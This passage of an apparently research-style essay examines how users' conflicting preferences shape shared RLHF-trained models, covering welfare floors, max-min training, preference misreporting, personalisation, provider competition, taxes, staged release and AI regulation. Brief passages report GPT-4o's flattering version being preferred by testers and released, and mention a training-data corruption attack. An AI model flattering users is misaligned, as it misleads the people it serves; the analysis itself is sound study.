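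People in this dataset also disagree partly about direction, with many giving a feature positive weight and many others giving the same feature negative weight. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agree on direction and differ in how much weight they give each feature, so floors should bind less often there.

Adding the floors greatly changes the participation externalities. If the developer removes a protected annotator, her constraint disappears and the model moves back towards the utilitarian optimum, so her participation counts as a large loss to others. The others do lose in total, but someone who shares her taste and is not at a floor herself will usually gain from the protection. This contradicts Wojtowicz and colleagues, who say that every other member of the population loses.

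The example shows the same reversal. Under the utilitarian rule, A's participation makes B and C each worse off by 1.0, while B and C together do A no harm, because she gets the frank, plain model with or without them. With zero floors, A's participation makes B and C each worse off by only 0.75, but their participation together now makes her worse off by 0.625.

This is Coase's point that harm is reciprocal. Nobody's tastes have changed, but the floor gives B and C an entitlement they lacked before, and the measure attributes the loss from honouring it to them. A developer who used participation externalities to find "harmful" contributors and drop their data would therefore exclude the people the floors were meant to protect.

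### Training for the worst-off group

Researchers had trained language models on a max-min objective before anyone described the impact space. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single reward model must fit a group with distinctive preferences badly, and that the unavoidable error grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. The paper's alternative first sorts people into a chosen number of groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best explains her choices, refitting the reward models, and repeating until the groups stop changing. It then trains the assistant in steps. Each step finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the assistant to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

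In a small test, they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. The simulated preferences came from a majority (80%) who wanted positive reviews and a minority (20%) who wanted short ones. With a single reward model, the reviews became positive but long. With the max-min objective, they were both positive and short. This is an easy case for compromise because a review can be both. A, B and C disagree about the same feature, so they can't all get what they want.

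A larger test used a model with seven billion parameters and three pairs of groups with different tastes, with GPT-4 simulating the groups. As the ratio between the groups in one pair went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained assistants beat the original model by each group's standards. The table gives the results for the group in each pair that was the minority when the data were uneven.

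| Training method | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 data | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 data | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The other group in each pair did about equally well under all three methods, with win rates between 53% and 58%. But the max-min models seem to have learned from evenly divided users, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward model trained on 1:1 data. Compared with that model, the max-min models raised the minority's win rate by 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. Each win rate comes from 50 test questions, so its standard error is about seven points. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the max-min objective helps once the data are even, though it shows convincingly that uneven data hurt a minority.

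In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) examined what happens when the worst-off group is also small. They repeated the film-review test, varying the minority's share of the data, and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly when it made up less than about 20%. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's choices, so a small group's model is unreliable, and training then prioritizes preferences that the group may not have.

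Their method learns a set of shared traits from everyone's choices and uses each group's own choices only to decide how to mix those traits. Far fewer numbers then have to be estimated from a small group's data. On tests of sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. The method should help most when the minority shares traits with everyone else. If the minority disagrees because of a trait that hardly anyone else has, the larger dataset adds little information about that trait.

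A more basic problem is that the max-min objective compares rewards from separate reward models. Bradley–Terry choices depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would explain its choices equally well but make the group look better off. Training might then favour another group. The impact-space approach avoids this by measuring everyone's welfare relative to a coin flip, but it still has to compare the lengths of preference vectors. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose own ideal model would spread its answers most evenly. The max-min rule may therefore favour a group because its preferences are weak or poorly measured, even when another group has more to lose.

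Other successors address the harm to everyone else. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains the assistant directly on choices and minimises a mixture of the average group's loss and the worst group's loss, with a number between 0 and 1 setting the balance. This loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, so a group that chooses inconsistently may count as worst-off however well the assistant serves it. *MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable in training and computationally demanding, because it needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that optimising a separate reward for each preference group narrowed the gaps between groups in a controlled setting.

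The strongest guarantees for groups come from letting a model answer users differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model whose responses depend on which groups a user belongs to, and those groups may overlap. With enough data, each group is guaranteed a certain share of the average utility it would get from the fixed mix of responses that suits it best. That share matches the best guarantee Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population, which is about 43% where their distortion bound is 2.34. A model that gave everyone the same mix could not guarantee this, because if three groups each valued only their own, different favourite response, at least one group would get no more than a third of its best average utility.

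Brodkey and colleagues tested the method with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group got about 93% of its benchmark, compared with 78% under Nash learning from human feedback. Small groups are a problem here too, because the number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

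### How one person can capture a floor

Under the utilitarian rule, if one of a million users lies about her preferences, the average shifts by about a millionth of her exaggeration. A floor removes this safeguard, because the rule must meet each person's floor no matter how many other users it makes worse off.

Suppose a million users have the tastes of A, B and C in equal proportions, and everyone has a floor of −0.1. The model is then frank 85% of the time, and everyone with B's tastes has a welfare of −0.1. If one of them reports (−20, 10) instead of (−2, 1), the rule calculates her harm as ten times as large and reduces the rate of frank answers to 76% for everyone. Her true welfare rises to −0.01, while each user with A's tastes loses 0.225.

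Floors at zero, or at a fraction of a person's own best, don't reward this lie, because multiplying a preference vector by ten leaves the constraint unchanged. But B can still exploit a zero floor by hiding a benefit she already enjoys. If she reports (−2, 0), claiming not to care about plain wording, the plain wording no longer offsets her loss from frankness under the rule. The model then becomes frank only half the time, which raises her welfare from 0 to 0.25 and lowers A's from 0.875 to 0.25.

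Under max-min, where everyone in the example has positive welfare, a person gains by seeming to care less. If B reports (−0.2, 0.1), so that she picks the cautious answer 55% of the time instead of 88%, she looks like the worst-off user. The rule then makes the model more cautious, which raises her true welfare from 0.25 to 0.34. Someone who answered carelessly, or whose fitted vector is short because she answered few questions, would get the same advantage unintentionally.

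Zero floors can also cause trouble when users are honest. Suppose a new user, D, doesn't care about frankness and slightly prefers technical wording, with the preference vector (0, −0.1). A floor of zero for D means that the model may not favour plain wording, so plain wording can no longer compensate B and C for frank answers or A for cautious ones. The only impact that satisfies all four floors is (0, 0), a model that flips a coin on every question. Protecting D from a loss of at most 0.025 wipes out everyone's gains, however many users there are. In general, zero floors for everybody leave only the coin flip whenever users' preferences point in enough different directions that any departure from it would make somebody worse off.

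Floors at or below zero can always be met together, because the coin flip satisfies them all. Positive floors may conflict. In the original example, no model gives all three users more than 0.25, so none could meet a floor of 0.3 for each user.

The public-spirit rule solves the problem of D, because others' gains easily justify her small loss. But the rule uses the length of her preference vector as reported, so she can restore her veto by exaggerating. Group floors reduce the effect of individual lies and average out some of the measurement noise, but they leave people like B unprotected inside a group that does well on average. As with voting rules, a developer must therefore either ignore how strongly people feel or give them a reason to misstate it.

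The developer also has to choose the floors. In the three-user example, A's welfare ranges from 1.5 to −0.17 depending on which guarantee the developer adopts, and each guarantee can reasonably be defended. Theorem 4 gives the amount by which each one reduces mean welfare, but whether that loss is acceptable is a judgement about fairness, on which A and B will probably disagree.

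## Would personal or competing models remove the problem?

If people conflict because they share a model, the simplest remedy is to stop sharing it. Personal models would remove much of the conflict over taste, such as how frank an assistant should be. But they cannot settle decisions that affect several people, and they may do more harm to people who don't use them than a shared model would. Competition between providers can also help, even if no provider cares about its users' interests, but only when the providers' biases differ and users can leave.

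### One model each

In the example with three users, A wants frank answers, B and C want cautious ones, and all three want plain wording. The best shared model gives them an average welfare of ⅓. If each had her own model, A would get 1.5 and B and C would get 0.75 each, for an average of 1. Two models would give the same average, because B and C want the same thing and could share one.

A developer can personalise a model in several ways. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, trained on one user's choices and added to a large model that stays fixed. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention person-specific adapters as a naive way to run a random dictatorship, with the system picking one adapter at random for each decision. A user embedding, which needs fewer resources, is a short list of numbers that describes a user's tastes, much like a preference vector. A single network takes it as input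 along with the question. A system prompt, a set of written instructions placed ahead of the conversation, needs the fewest resources because it requires no training, but it can only draw on behaviour the model has already learned.

Users still share most of the parameters with each of these methods. OpenAI's models learned to mention goblins from training for an optional personality, and they did so even with people who had never chosen it. A personal setting therefore does not guarantee that training for it affects only the people who choose it.

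Some experimental evidence suggests that personalisation serves people better. In the coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues, a model given each user's group memberships produced better results for the worst-served group than a method that treated everyone alike. But they did not test whether one group's data still affected what another group received, and no one seems to have measured this for personal chatbots.

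### What a personal model gives up

Users who share a model also benefit from one another's feedback. Suppose B answers five comparisons between plain and technical wording, with a 73% chance of picking the plain answer each time. There is a 12% chance that most of her answers will favour technical wording, in which case a model trained on them alone would get her preference backwards. Pooling her answers with five each from A and C, who share her taste, cuts that risk to about 3%. This benefit is a positive participation externality, and users would lose it if their models were fully separate.

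The developer wants to pool the answers about wording and keep the answers about frankness separate. To do so, it has to learn which preferences people share, often from the same few answers.

Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments suggest that the loss matters in practice, since small groups did better when the method learned shared traits from everyone's choices than when each group had a separate reward model. One person is a far smaller group than any they tested. User embeddings can use the same approach, since the network learns from everyone and only the short list of numbers has to come from the individual. But other people's choices then influence what that person gets again.

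### Competition between biased providers

Choosing among existing models avoids the cost of training one for each person, but the companies that make those models have their own aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies whether competition can protect a user from providers whose aims all differ from hers.

In their model, several providers each commit to a policy for how their AI will converse. A user, Alice, learns the policies, consults the AIs and then takes an action. How good the action is depends on facts that she cannot observe but the AIs have some information about. The providers care only about which action she takes. A drug company, for instance, would be happy for a doctor to prescribe its product even on a rival AI's advice.

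The main assumption is that Alice's utility lies close to the convex hull of the providers' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Formally, there must be non-negative weights w_i that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state of the world y

|Σ_i w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

where U_i is provider i's utility, u is Alice's, and ε is the error. No single provider has to be close to her. Suppose two drug companies both care about the patient, but each also gets a bonus of b when the doctor prescribes its own drug. If every treatment uses one drug or the other, exactly one company gets the bonus each time. The average of their utilities is then the patient's benefit plus a constant, so ε is zero.

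If some patients need no drug, neither company earns a bonus from them. The average is then biased towards prescribing something over prescribing nothing, and the smallest possible ε is b/4. Competition can correct for providers' biases when they run in different directions, but the guarantee weakens when all the providers share the same bias.

The guarantee is simplest when Alice evaluates the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best. In every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no provider can gain by changing its policy alone, her expected utility is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her. Suppose instead that she fell short by more than 2ε. Any provider could then get her to choose its AI by adopting the perfectly aligned policy. In equilibrium, no provider would gain from this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities would not rise. But that average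 tracks Alice's utility to within ε both before and after the switch, so she could gain at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

This works even if she does not know the weights. If she consults all the AIs instead of choosing one, the same bound holds as long as a perfectly aligned AI could have shown her the best action.

### How close do combinations of models come?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of imperfect models can match a person's preferences better than the best single model does. They had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its scores as the preferences to be matched. Then they created 100 imperfect copies of the model by rewording its instructions. The best weighted combination's mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single copy's. When the target was people's average ratings of films, the reduction was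 about 75%, or 71% if the weights had to sum to 1. A simple average of the copies did worse than the best single copy on films, so the weights matter. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than the best single model did.

These tests measure average error, whereas the theorem requires a bound on the worst case. Error can also remain large after a large reduction. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, most people's values lay outside the range the models covered, which is a reason for doubt. Chance accounts for some of that spread, and a model's answers are not the same as its maker's aims. But if every provider's aims lean away from a person's values, no weighted average of those aims will lean towards her values.

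The researchers also simulated the competition in small games with up to six providers, three to five states of the world and one round of conversation. They let the providers take turns improving their policies until none could gain, and separately searched for the equilibrium that was worst for Alice. Her utility never fell below the theoretical bound and was usually well above it, although it equaled the bound in a few cases. Adding a second provider usually increased her utility by a large amount.

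The theory requires Alice to know how each AI will behave, draw the right conclusions from what it tells her and recognise which one serves her best. Users who tried GPT-4o before release liked its flattery, so a provider can sometimes win people over with a policy that is bad for them. Alice also has a single utility function, so she can represent a million users only if they all want the same thing. This leaves out the conflict between A, B and C.

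### When the users disagree

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users with different preferences. It compares a market where providers can offer each user a different policy with one where each provider must offer everyone the same policy, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download.

They define two conditions. Under weak market alignment, a provider's utility is roughly a sum of separate terms, one for each user, and each user's utility is roughly a weighted sum of the terms that concern her:

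provider j's utility ≈ Σ_i λ_ji F_ji(a_i, y) + constant

user i's utility ≈ Σ_j w_ji F_ji(a_i, y) + constant

F_ji measures how much provider j likes what user i does, and none of the weights are negative. This describes a company that counts prescriptions and gives some doctors more weight than others, but not a company that cares only whether its candidate wins an election, because the value of one vote then depends on how everyone else votes.

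Strong market alignment requires each provider's utility to be roughly a weighted sum of the users' utilities. The weights can be very unequal, but every user must have some weight in at least one provider's sum.

With personalisation, weak alignment is enough. In every equilibrium, each user gets at least

u_i* − 2ε_U − 2ε_P Σ_j (w_ji/λ_ji)

Here u_i* is what she would get from a perfectly aligned AI that used only the information all the relevant providers have in common. ε_U and ε_P are the errors in the approximations for users and providers. The sum is large when the providers whose aims matter most to her give her little weight, so the guarantee can be weakest for people the industry mostly ignores. The condition only has to hold for some of the providers, and others can join the market without weakening it.

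The proof is much like the one for Alice. A provider can improve its offer to one user without changing what other users see, so the providers in effect compete for each user separately.

### What one policy for everyone can cost

Without personalisation, weak alignment guarantees almost nothing. Collina and colleagues prove this with an example, to which we add numbers here. Two users each have to find the one correct option out of 100. Finding it is worth 1, and opting out is worth 0.02, more than the 0.01 expected from a blind guess. Both providers know the answer. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if user 1 finds the answer and 0.75 if user 2 opts out. Provider 2 has the opposite preferences.

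If both providers withhold the answer, both users opt out and each provider gets a utility of 0.75. A provider that revealed the answer would reveal it to both users, and its utility would fall to 0.25. Withholding it is therefore an equilibrium, which leaves each user with 0.02 instead of 1.

With personalisation, the providers no longer stay silent, because provider 1 can tell user 1 the answer and say nothing to user 2, while provider 2 does the reverse. Both users then get 1, but each provider gets only 0.25. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older result by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete away their profits. Providers might therefore prefer not to personalise if they could all agree on it.

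Under a single policy, revealing the answer is an equilibrium as well as silence. If both providers already reveal it, neither can prevent anyone from learning it by withholding it alone. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium a real market would reach.

Strong alignment rules out the bad outcome if each provider has a policy that is best for every user at once, such as revealing everything it knows. If no such policy exists, the provider can first ask the user who she is and then follow the policy that is best for her. She has no reason to lie, since another person's policy can't be better for her than her own. This adds one round of conversation and is another way to personalise the model, much like asking an assistant for a different tone.

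The two kinds of market also respond differently to new users. In another of the paper's examples, a single provider serves one user and tells her everything, which gives her a utility of 1. A second user then joins, and the provider would benefit if the second user stayed uninformed. With one policy for both, the provider stops informing either of them. This externality lowers the first user's utility to ⅔, even though the two users have exactly the same tastes. With personal policies and weak alignment, the original users keep their guarantees no matter who joins.

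To test how realistic the conditions are, the researchers used American opinion surveys from 2017 and 2021, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted combinations of models matched each group's answers better than any single model, and the match improved with more models. Some groups were consistently harder to match, including people who described themselves as very conservative. The experiment tests only half of weak alignment, because the researchers defined the providers' utilities so that they split into a separate part for each user.

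Strong alignment fitted worse, with errors about 30–40% larger. The guarantee multiplies its error by a factor that measures how poorly the providers cover a group. With one provider, this factor was about 7 for the best model and over 10,000 for the worst, and it fell steeply when one or two more providers were added. Even a factor of 7 is a problem, because an error of 0.05 would then allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

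### Why users may not leave

Both papers by Collina and colleagues treat an AI's quality as independent of how many people use it. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) drops this assumption. In its model, two platforms learn from their users which recommendations work, and each wants as many users as possible. The users all have the same tastes, so disagreement among them does not cause any of the problems that arise.

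Competition works perfectly when there is a single user, because she goes to whichever platform has the better algorithm. With many users, the outcome also depends on which platform has their data. Suppose the best algorithm is worth 50 to a user if it is trained on her data alone and 90 if it is trained on everyone's. When the platforms keep their data separate, users gather on one platform, and Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that equilibrium quality can be anywhere from 50 to 90. A platform that offers 70 can keep all its users even if a rival would give them 90 once they had all moved, because the first person to move would get at most 50. Each user who stays makes leaving less worthwhile for the others. The first platform to enter the market can keep everyone this way.

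Sharing the data creates another problem because it can lead platforms to experiment too little. To learn, a platform sometimes has to try a recommendation that may turn out badly. When everyone benefits from what it learns, each user would rather other people took the risks, so platforms compete for users by experimenting less. Jagadeesan and colleagues construct cases in which every symmetric equilibrium (one where both platforms use the same algorithm) then falls short of the best achievable quality, although users still do no worse than they would alone.

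How far this applies to chatbots depends on how much an assistant improves with each additional user. Much of an assistant's knowledge comes from text that any developer can collect, so users should find it easier to leave. The gap between 50 and 90 also disappears in the model if users care only about the next recommendation.

Where tastes differ, leaving can hurt the people who stay. If C leaves the pooled model in the three-user example and takes her data with her, the model becomes franker, which helps A and hurts B. When members of a dissatisfied minority leave one at a time, each departure makes the model worse for the rest of the minority. Those who remain may not find a good alternative, since Waldfogel's work suggests that a market with high fixed costs will not offer a product for every taste.

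### Decisions that people share

A hospital with one kidney and two patients can't give each citizen the allocation she prefers. Even if every citizen had a personal model that reflected her views exactly, the hospital would still need a rule for combining the models' recommendations. The same is true of a food charity with one donation to deliver. Personal models can make people's preferences easier to consult, but the hospital or charity must still choose between averaging, voting and a lottery. Three of the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse concern decisions of this kind, and only the chatbot data concern something a developer could plausibly personalise.

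Competition between providers may make the effects on outsiders worse. The theory of competing providers assumes that each user's utility depends only on her own action, which rules out the harm that one person's use of an AI can do to others. When such harm is possible, the competition that the proof relies on works against outsiders, because a provider that refuses to write a fake review can lose the customer to one that will. Serving users better can therefore widen the gap between direct and social alignment.

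A shared model can sometimes protect people from one another. Suppose ten users each gain 1 from having an assistant write a fake review, and each review harms each of the other nine by 0.2. With personal models, everyone allows fake reviews, and each user ends up with 1 − 9 × 0.2 = −0.8. If the ten had to choose one rule for everyone, they would ban fake reviews and get 0 each. To get that result, the developer would have to ask users what the assistant should do for everybody, since users who rated only their own chats would still reward fake reviews. People who read the reviews but don't use the assistant would have no say in either case.

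This argument rests on the structure of the problem, and no study seems to have measured whether personalised assistants harm non-users more than shared ones do. Personal or competing models would probably reduce some harms. More varied assistants could make people's work less alike, and checking a security professional's identity already lets a provider relax refusals meant for attackers. But neither personalisation nor competition gives a provider much reason to consider losses to people who are not its customers.

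## What can developers' rules, taxes and law do about it?

Developers have the most direct control over how users affect one another, because they decide whose preferences count whenever they hire annotators, choose a default or design a reward. Taxes and staged release are designed for harms to the public. Before either could be used to address conflicts between users, someone would have to measure who gains and who loses. The European Union's AI Act has no provision on how developers should weigh users' conflicting preferences, although two of its requirements for high-risk systems come close.

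### Who sets the weights?

Someone has to choose each person's weight in the utilitarian rule, the odds in a lottery and the level of a welfare floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such choices "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but add that developers who use pooled RLHF already exercise this power when they select annotators. In the three-user example, error-free labels make the model frank a third of the time. If the labelling company hired two people with A's taste instead of one, the model would be frank half the time, even though nobody had decided that A's welfare should count for more.

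Calculating the impact vector would let people see such choices and object to them, but Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should make the choices. Good intentions alone don't qualify someone to make them. Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfectly altruistic AI operator who tries to carry out society's wishes. If she misreads those wishes, or they change, she becomes a dictator. Korinek and Balwit consider this a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct her.

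### What the companies' own rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document, describes how the company's models should behave and ranks instructions by authority. Broadly, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. A user can change a default such as the assistant's tone, but cannot authorise help with building a biological weapon. The ranking therefore settles many conflicts between a user and the outside world, but it does not determine which tone should be the default when sixty users want one and forty want another.

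Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses one effect between users more directly. Because many people send Claude similar messages, the constitution treats each answer as a policy and suggests imagining everyone who could plausibly have sent the same message. It says some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. For example, if an answer would give 999 people one unit of benefit each but let one person do 2,000 units of harm, refusing is better overall, although the 999 lose that benefit.

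This reasoning gives little guidance on differences of taste. The constitution does encourage conduct that people with a wide range of views could reasonably accept. This resembles a welfare floor, but the constitution doesn't set the floor's level or give a way to check whether a group has fallen below it.

Both companies have also asked the public for input. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised parts of it in response to the disagreements, though it decided which changes to adopt.

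In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI system. Anthropic then trained a model on principles that groups with different opinions supported. Looking for agreement is a sensible way to write general rules, but it leaves out the principles that divide people, which are the most likely to create externalities between users.

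### Norms, laws, markets and architecture

Korinek and Balwit name four ways to make AI systems serve society as well as their operators: social norms, laws, markets and architecture. They develop only the first two. Competition between providers is an example of markets, and building a voting rule or a welfare floor into training would be an example of architecture.

Norms work through people such as developers, who may refuse to build something they consider unethical, and customers, who may stop paying for it. Korinek and Balwit think norms are powerful among individuals but insufficient for corporations, which they influence only through staff, customers and shareholders. Pressure from customers is also likely to favour groups large enough to affect the company's revenue.

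Laws can ban a use of AI, require a minimum standard, give injured people a right to sue, or tax an activity that society wants to reduce but not eliminate. A ban would not help when some users want a model to be frank and others don't, because banning either style would harm the users who want it.

Korinek and Balwit also suggest something that fits the problem better, which is to assess AI systems for their effects on society, much as governments assess a proposed motorway or pipeline for its effects on the environment. Before releasing an update, a developer could report how it would change the welfare of users with different preferences. Korinek and Balwit also argue for placing some rules directly on AI systems, in part because an algorithm can be easier to check than a person. For example, it was hard to tell whether individual loan officers were biased, but an examiner can give a lending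 algorithm the same application, or an assistant the same question, as often as necessary.

### What a tax would have to measure

Faivre and Cen (2026) explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that, to apply Pigou's remedy, a government has to choose what quantity to tax (the tax base) and who pays. The rate should ideally equal the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit of that quantity does to other people.

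Data centres are a fairly easy case because utilities already meter their electricity and water. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But separating AI from other computing is difficult, and a gallon of water matters more in a dry region than in a wet one.

Faivre and Cen list eight potential externalities, including higher utility bills, lost jobs, misinformation, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk, but not the effect of one user's preferences on another user's assistant. The tax bases they discuss, such as electricity, computing time, tokens and profits, would not capture this effect either. A model uses roughly the same electricity per word whether it is frank or cautious. If cautious answers tend to be longer, a tax on tokens would unintentionally encourage frankness.

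A tax aimed at the conflict itself would have to measure each user's welfare. Suppose a government charged the developer for every loss a user suffered compared with a coin flip. If the model always used plain wording and was frank between 40% and 75% of the time, no user would be worse off and the developer would owe nothing. Mean welfare is highest at 75%, but the tax would give the developer no reason to prefer that to 40%.

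The problem with the tax is that it counts users' losses but not their gains. A government could also credit the developer for the gains, but it would then have to calculate everyone's welfare, and with that information it could tell the developer which model to train. The tax bills would also depend on estimates of individual preferences, and these estimates were unreliable in the chatbot data.

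A developer might pass the tax on through higher subscription prices, and B could then end up paying for the harm done to her. Faivre and Cen point out that higher prices can be useful when they reduce demand for a harmful product. Here, though, higher prices would drive some users away without improving the model for those who stayed.

A government could instead reduce the tax for models that pass a public benchmark, such as a minimum level of welfare for the worst-off group of users. Faivre and Cen consider exemptions of this kind for safety, fairness and privacy, but warn that firms may learn to pass the test while changing little else. They also doubt that every harm should have a price. Taxing discrimination or loss of privacy could imply that some of it is acceptable if the firm pays.

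Taxes may be more useful here as a source of money. Faivre and Cen report that the United States provided at least $55 million in the 2026 fiscal year for AI research at its national standards institute, including up to $10 million for the institute's AI standards centre. A tax on the industry could pay for independent auditors to measure how a model treats different groups of users. Nobody would have to put a price on B's loss, and the tax could be on something simple, such as profits. The law would have to reserve the revenue for these audits, since governments could otherwise spend it on other things.

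### Testing before release

A tax can fail when the developer and the regulator disagree about how much harm to expect, even if everyone agrees on what counts as harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* with a two-period model. In the first period, a developer can sell an AI product to everyone or test it on a limited number of people. In the second, it releases the product fully or withdraws it, based on what the test revealed.

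Each additional user does a little harm to every household and to the developer. The developer is a monopolist and charges users everything the product is worth to them, so it takes their benefits fully into account. But it considers only its own share of the harm. Suppose there are 99 households, the product is worth 1 to each, and each user does harm h to every household and to the developer. Society gains from another user only if the total harm, 100h, is less than 1, while the developer gains if h is less than 1.

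One remedy is to charge the developer afterwards for the harm that households actually suffer. This works if the developer and society have the same expectations. But suppose society expects h to be 0.02, so that each user would do harm worth 2 in total, twice the product's value. A more optimistic developer that expects h to be 0.005 predicts a tax of about 0.5 per user and goes ahead.

The regulator could instead set the tax in advance, based on the harm it expects. The developer then faces society's estimate of the harm to households, but it still makes the test too large. Because it is optimistic, it thinks the test will probably show that the product is worth releasing, and so it places a higher value on running one. In the model, the chance that a test on μ people produces useful information is (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number that guarantees a result and α is between 0 and 1. When the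 product is too risky for immediate release, the best size for the test is

μ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ. N is the number of households, and Λ is the expected benefit of the information, per household, divided by the cost of exposing one more person.

For example, suppose there are ten million households, κ is one million and α is ½. If society's estimate of Λ is 0.1, the test should include 250,000 people, which gives it a 50% chance of producing information. A developer that estimated Λ at 0.2 would want to include one million people.

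A tax could correct for this if the regulator knew the developer's expectations, but the regulator can't observe them. If asked, the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less tax. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best tax proportional to sales can lead the developer to make the right final release decision, but generally leads it to run a test of the wrong size.

The proposed solution is to control quantities directly. The regulator caps the test at the size that is best for society, then approves or withdraws the product according to the results. In the model, no developer is more pessimistic than society and all of them neglect harm to others, so every developer wants a test at least as large as the cap. The regulator therefore gets the right size without knowing what each developer expects. This policy achieves the social optimum even when a company cannot be made to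 pay more than its revenue, which is another case where charging for actual harm fails.

"Optimum" here means best according to society's expectations. If the developer's optimism proves justified, the cap will have delayed a useful product. The regulator must also know how valuable the product is and how quickly a test yields information, and withdrawal must end the harm completely. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a payment that jumps at the desired test size could have the same effect as the cap, so the case against taxes does not apply to every tax.

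The model is also hard to apply to conflicts between users because its households are all identical and suffer the same harm. More testing can show whether a product is good for such households, but when users A and B disagree, it can only measure their disagreement more precisely. OpenAI did test its flattering version of GPT-4o on a limited number of users, and their approval contributed to the mistaken decision to release it. A staged process for updates would need testers with a range of preferences, a comparison of each group's welfare under the old and new models, and a limit, set in advance, on how much any group could lose.

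### Which company should the rule cover?

A developer often supplies a model to another firm, which adapts it for a particular use. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari analyse a game in which the two firms share the revenue and a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both. They find that a weak standard imposed only on the firm that adapts the model can make the product less safe than it would be with no standard. A stronger, well-placed standard can benefit both firms.

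A weak rule might backfire. Suppose the two firms would reach a safety level of 6 without regulation, and a law then requires the downstream firm to reach 5. The developer can do less work on safety because it knows its partner must make up any shortfall below 5, so the product may end up at 5 instead of 6.

A rule about users' welfare could have a similar effect. If the law made a hospital responsible for ensuring that its assistant served every group of patients adequately, the developer might leave the problem to the hospital, which may be able to change little more than the system prompt. Nobody seems to have tested whether the result extends beyond safety in this way.

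### Agents with more than one principal

An assistant that can act also raises the question of whose instructions it should follow. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines this using the economics of delegation and the common law of agency, which covers relationships where one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) and under her control. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it should ask for permission or who is liable if it harms somebody.

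Employers and clients usually manage human agents through incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these methods may work badly for AI agents because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at great speed and scale. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

A shared agent's principals may conflict with each other. Suppose A and B use the same agent to manage a joint budget, and A wants to take risks while B wants to save. An agent perfectly loyal to either would fail the other. Visibility would help B find out that the agent had followed A's instructions, and liability might give her someone to claim against. Inclusivity comes closest to addressing the underlying problem, but taking everyone's interests into account still requires deciding how much weight each person gets.

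### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act mostly concerns harm to individuals and the public. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm to those people or to others. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include threats to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Neither provision would normally cover a user who finds her assistant too blunt because other people like bluntness.

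The Act's documentation rules could still help her. Developers of general-purpose models must generally record the main choices they made in training, including what they designed the model to optimise, and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. The Office could then learn which rewards a developer had chosen. But the Act does not require the developer to say how those rewards affect users who disagree.

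The two closest provisions apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, which usually excludes ordinary chatbots. Once they take effect, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release will have to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later training data. Where appropriate, they will also have to guard against people who deliberately corrupt the training data. This second duty could cover an attack like the one in *LLM Hypnosis* on a high-risk system. Neither provision covers honest users whose ordinary preferences make a model worse for others.

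California's law on frontier models is less relevant, since it concerns catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents. Discrimination law might help if a model consistently served people of one religion or ethnic group badly, but people who prefer cautious answers are not a protected group.

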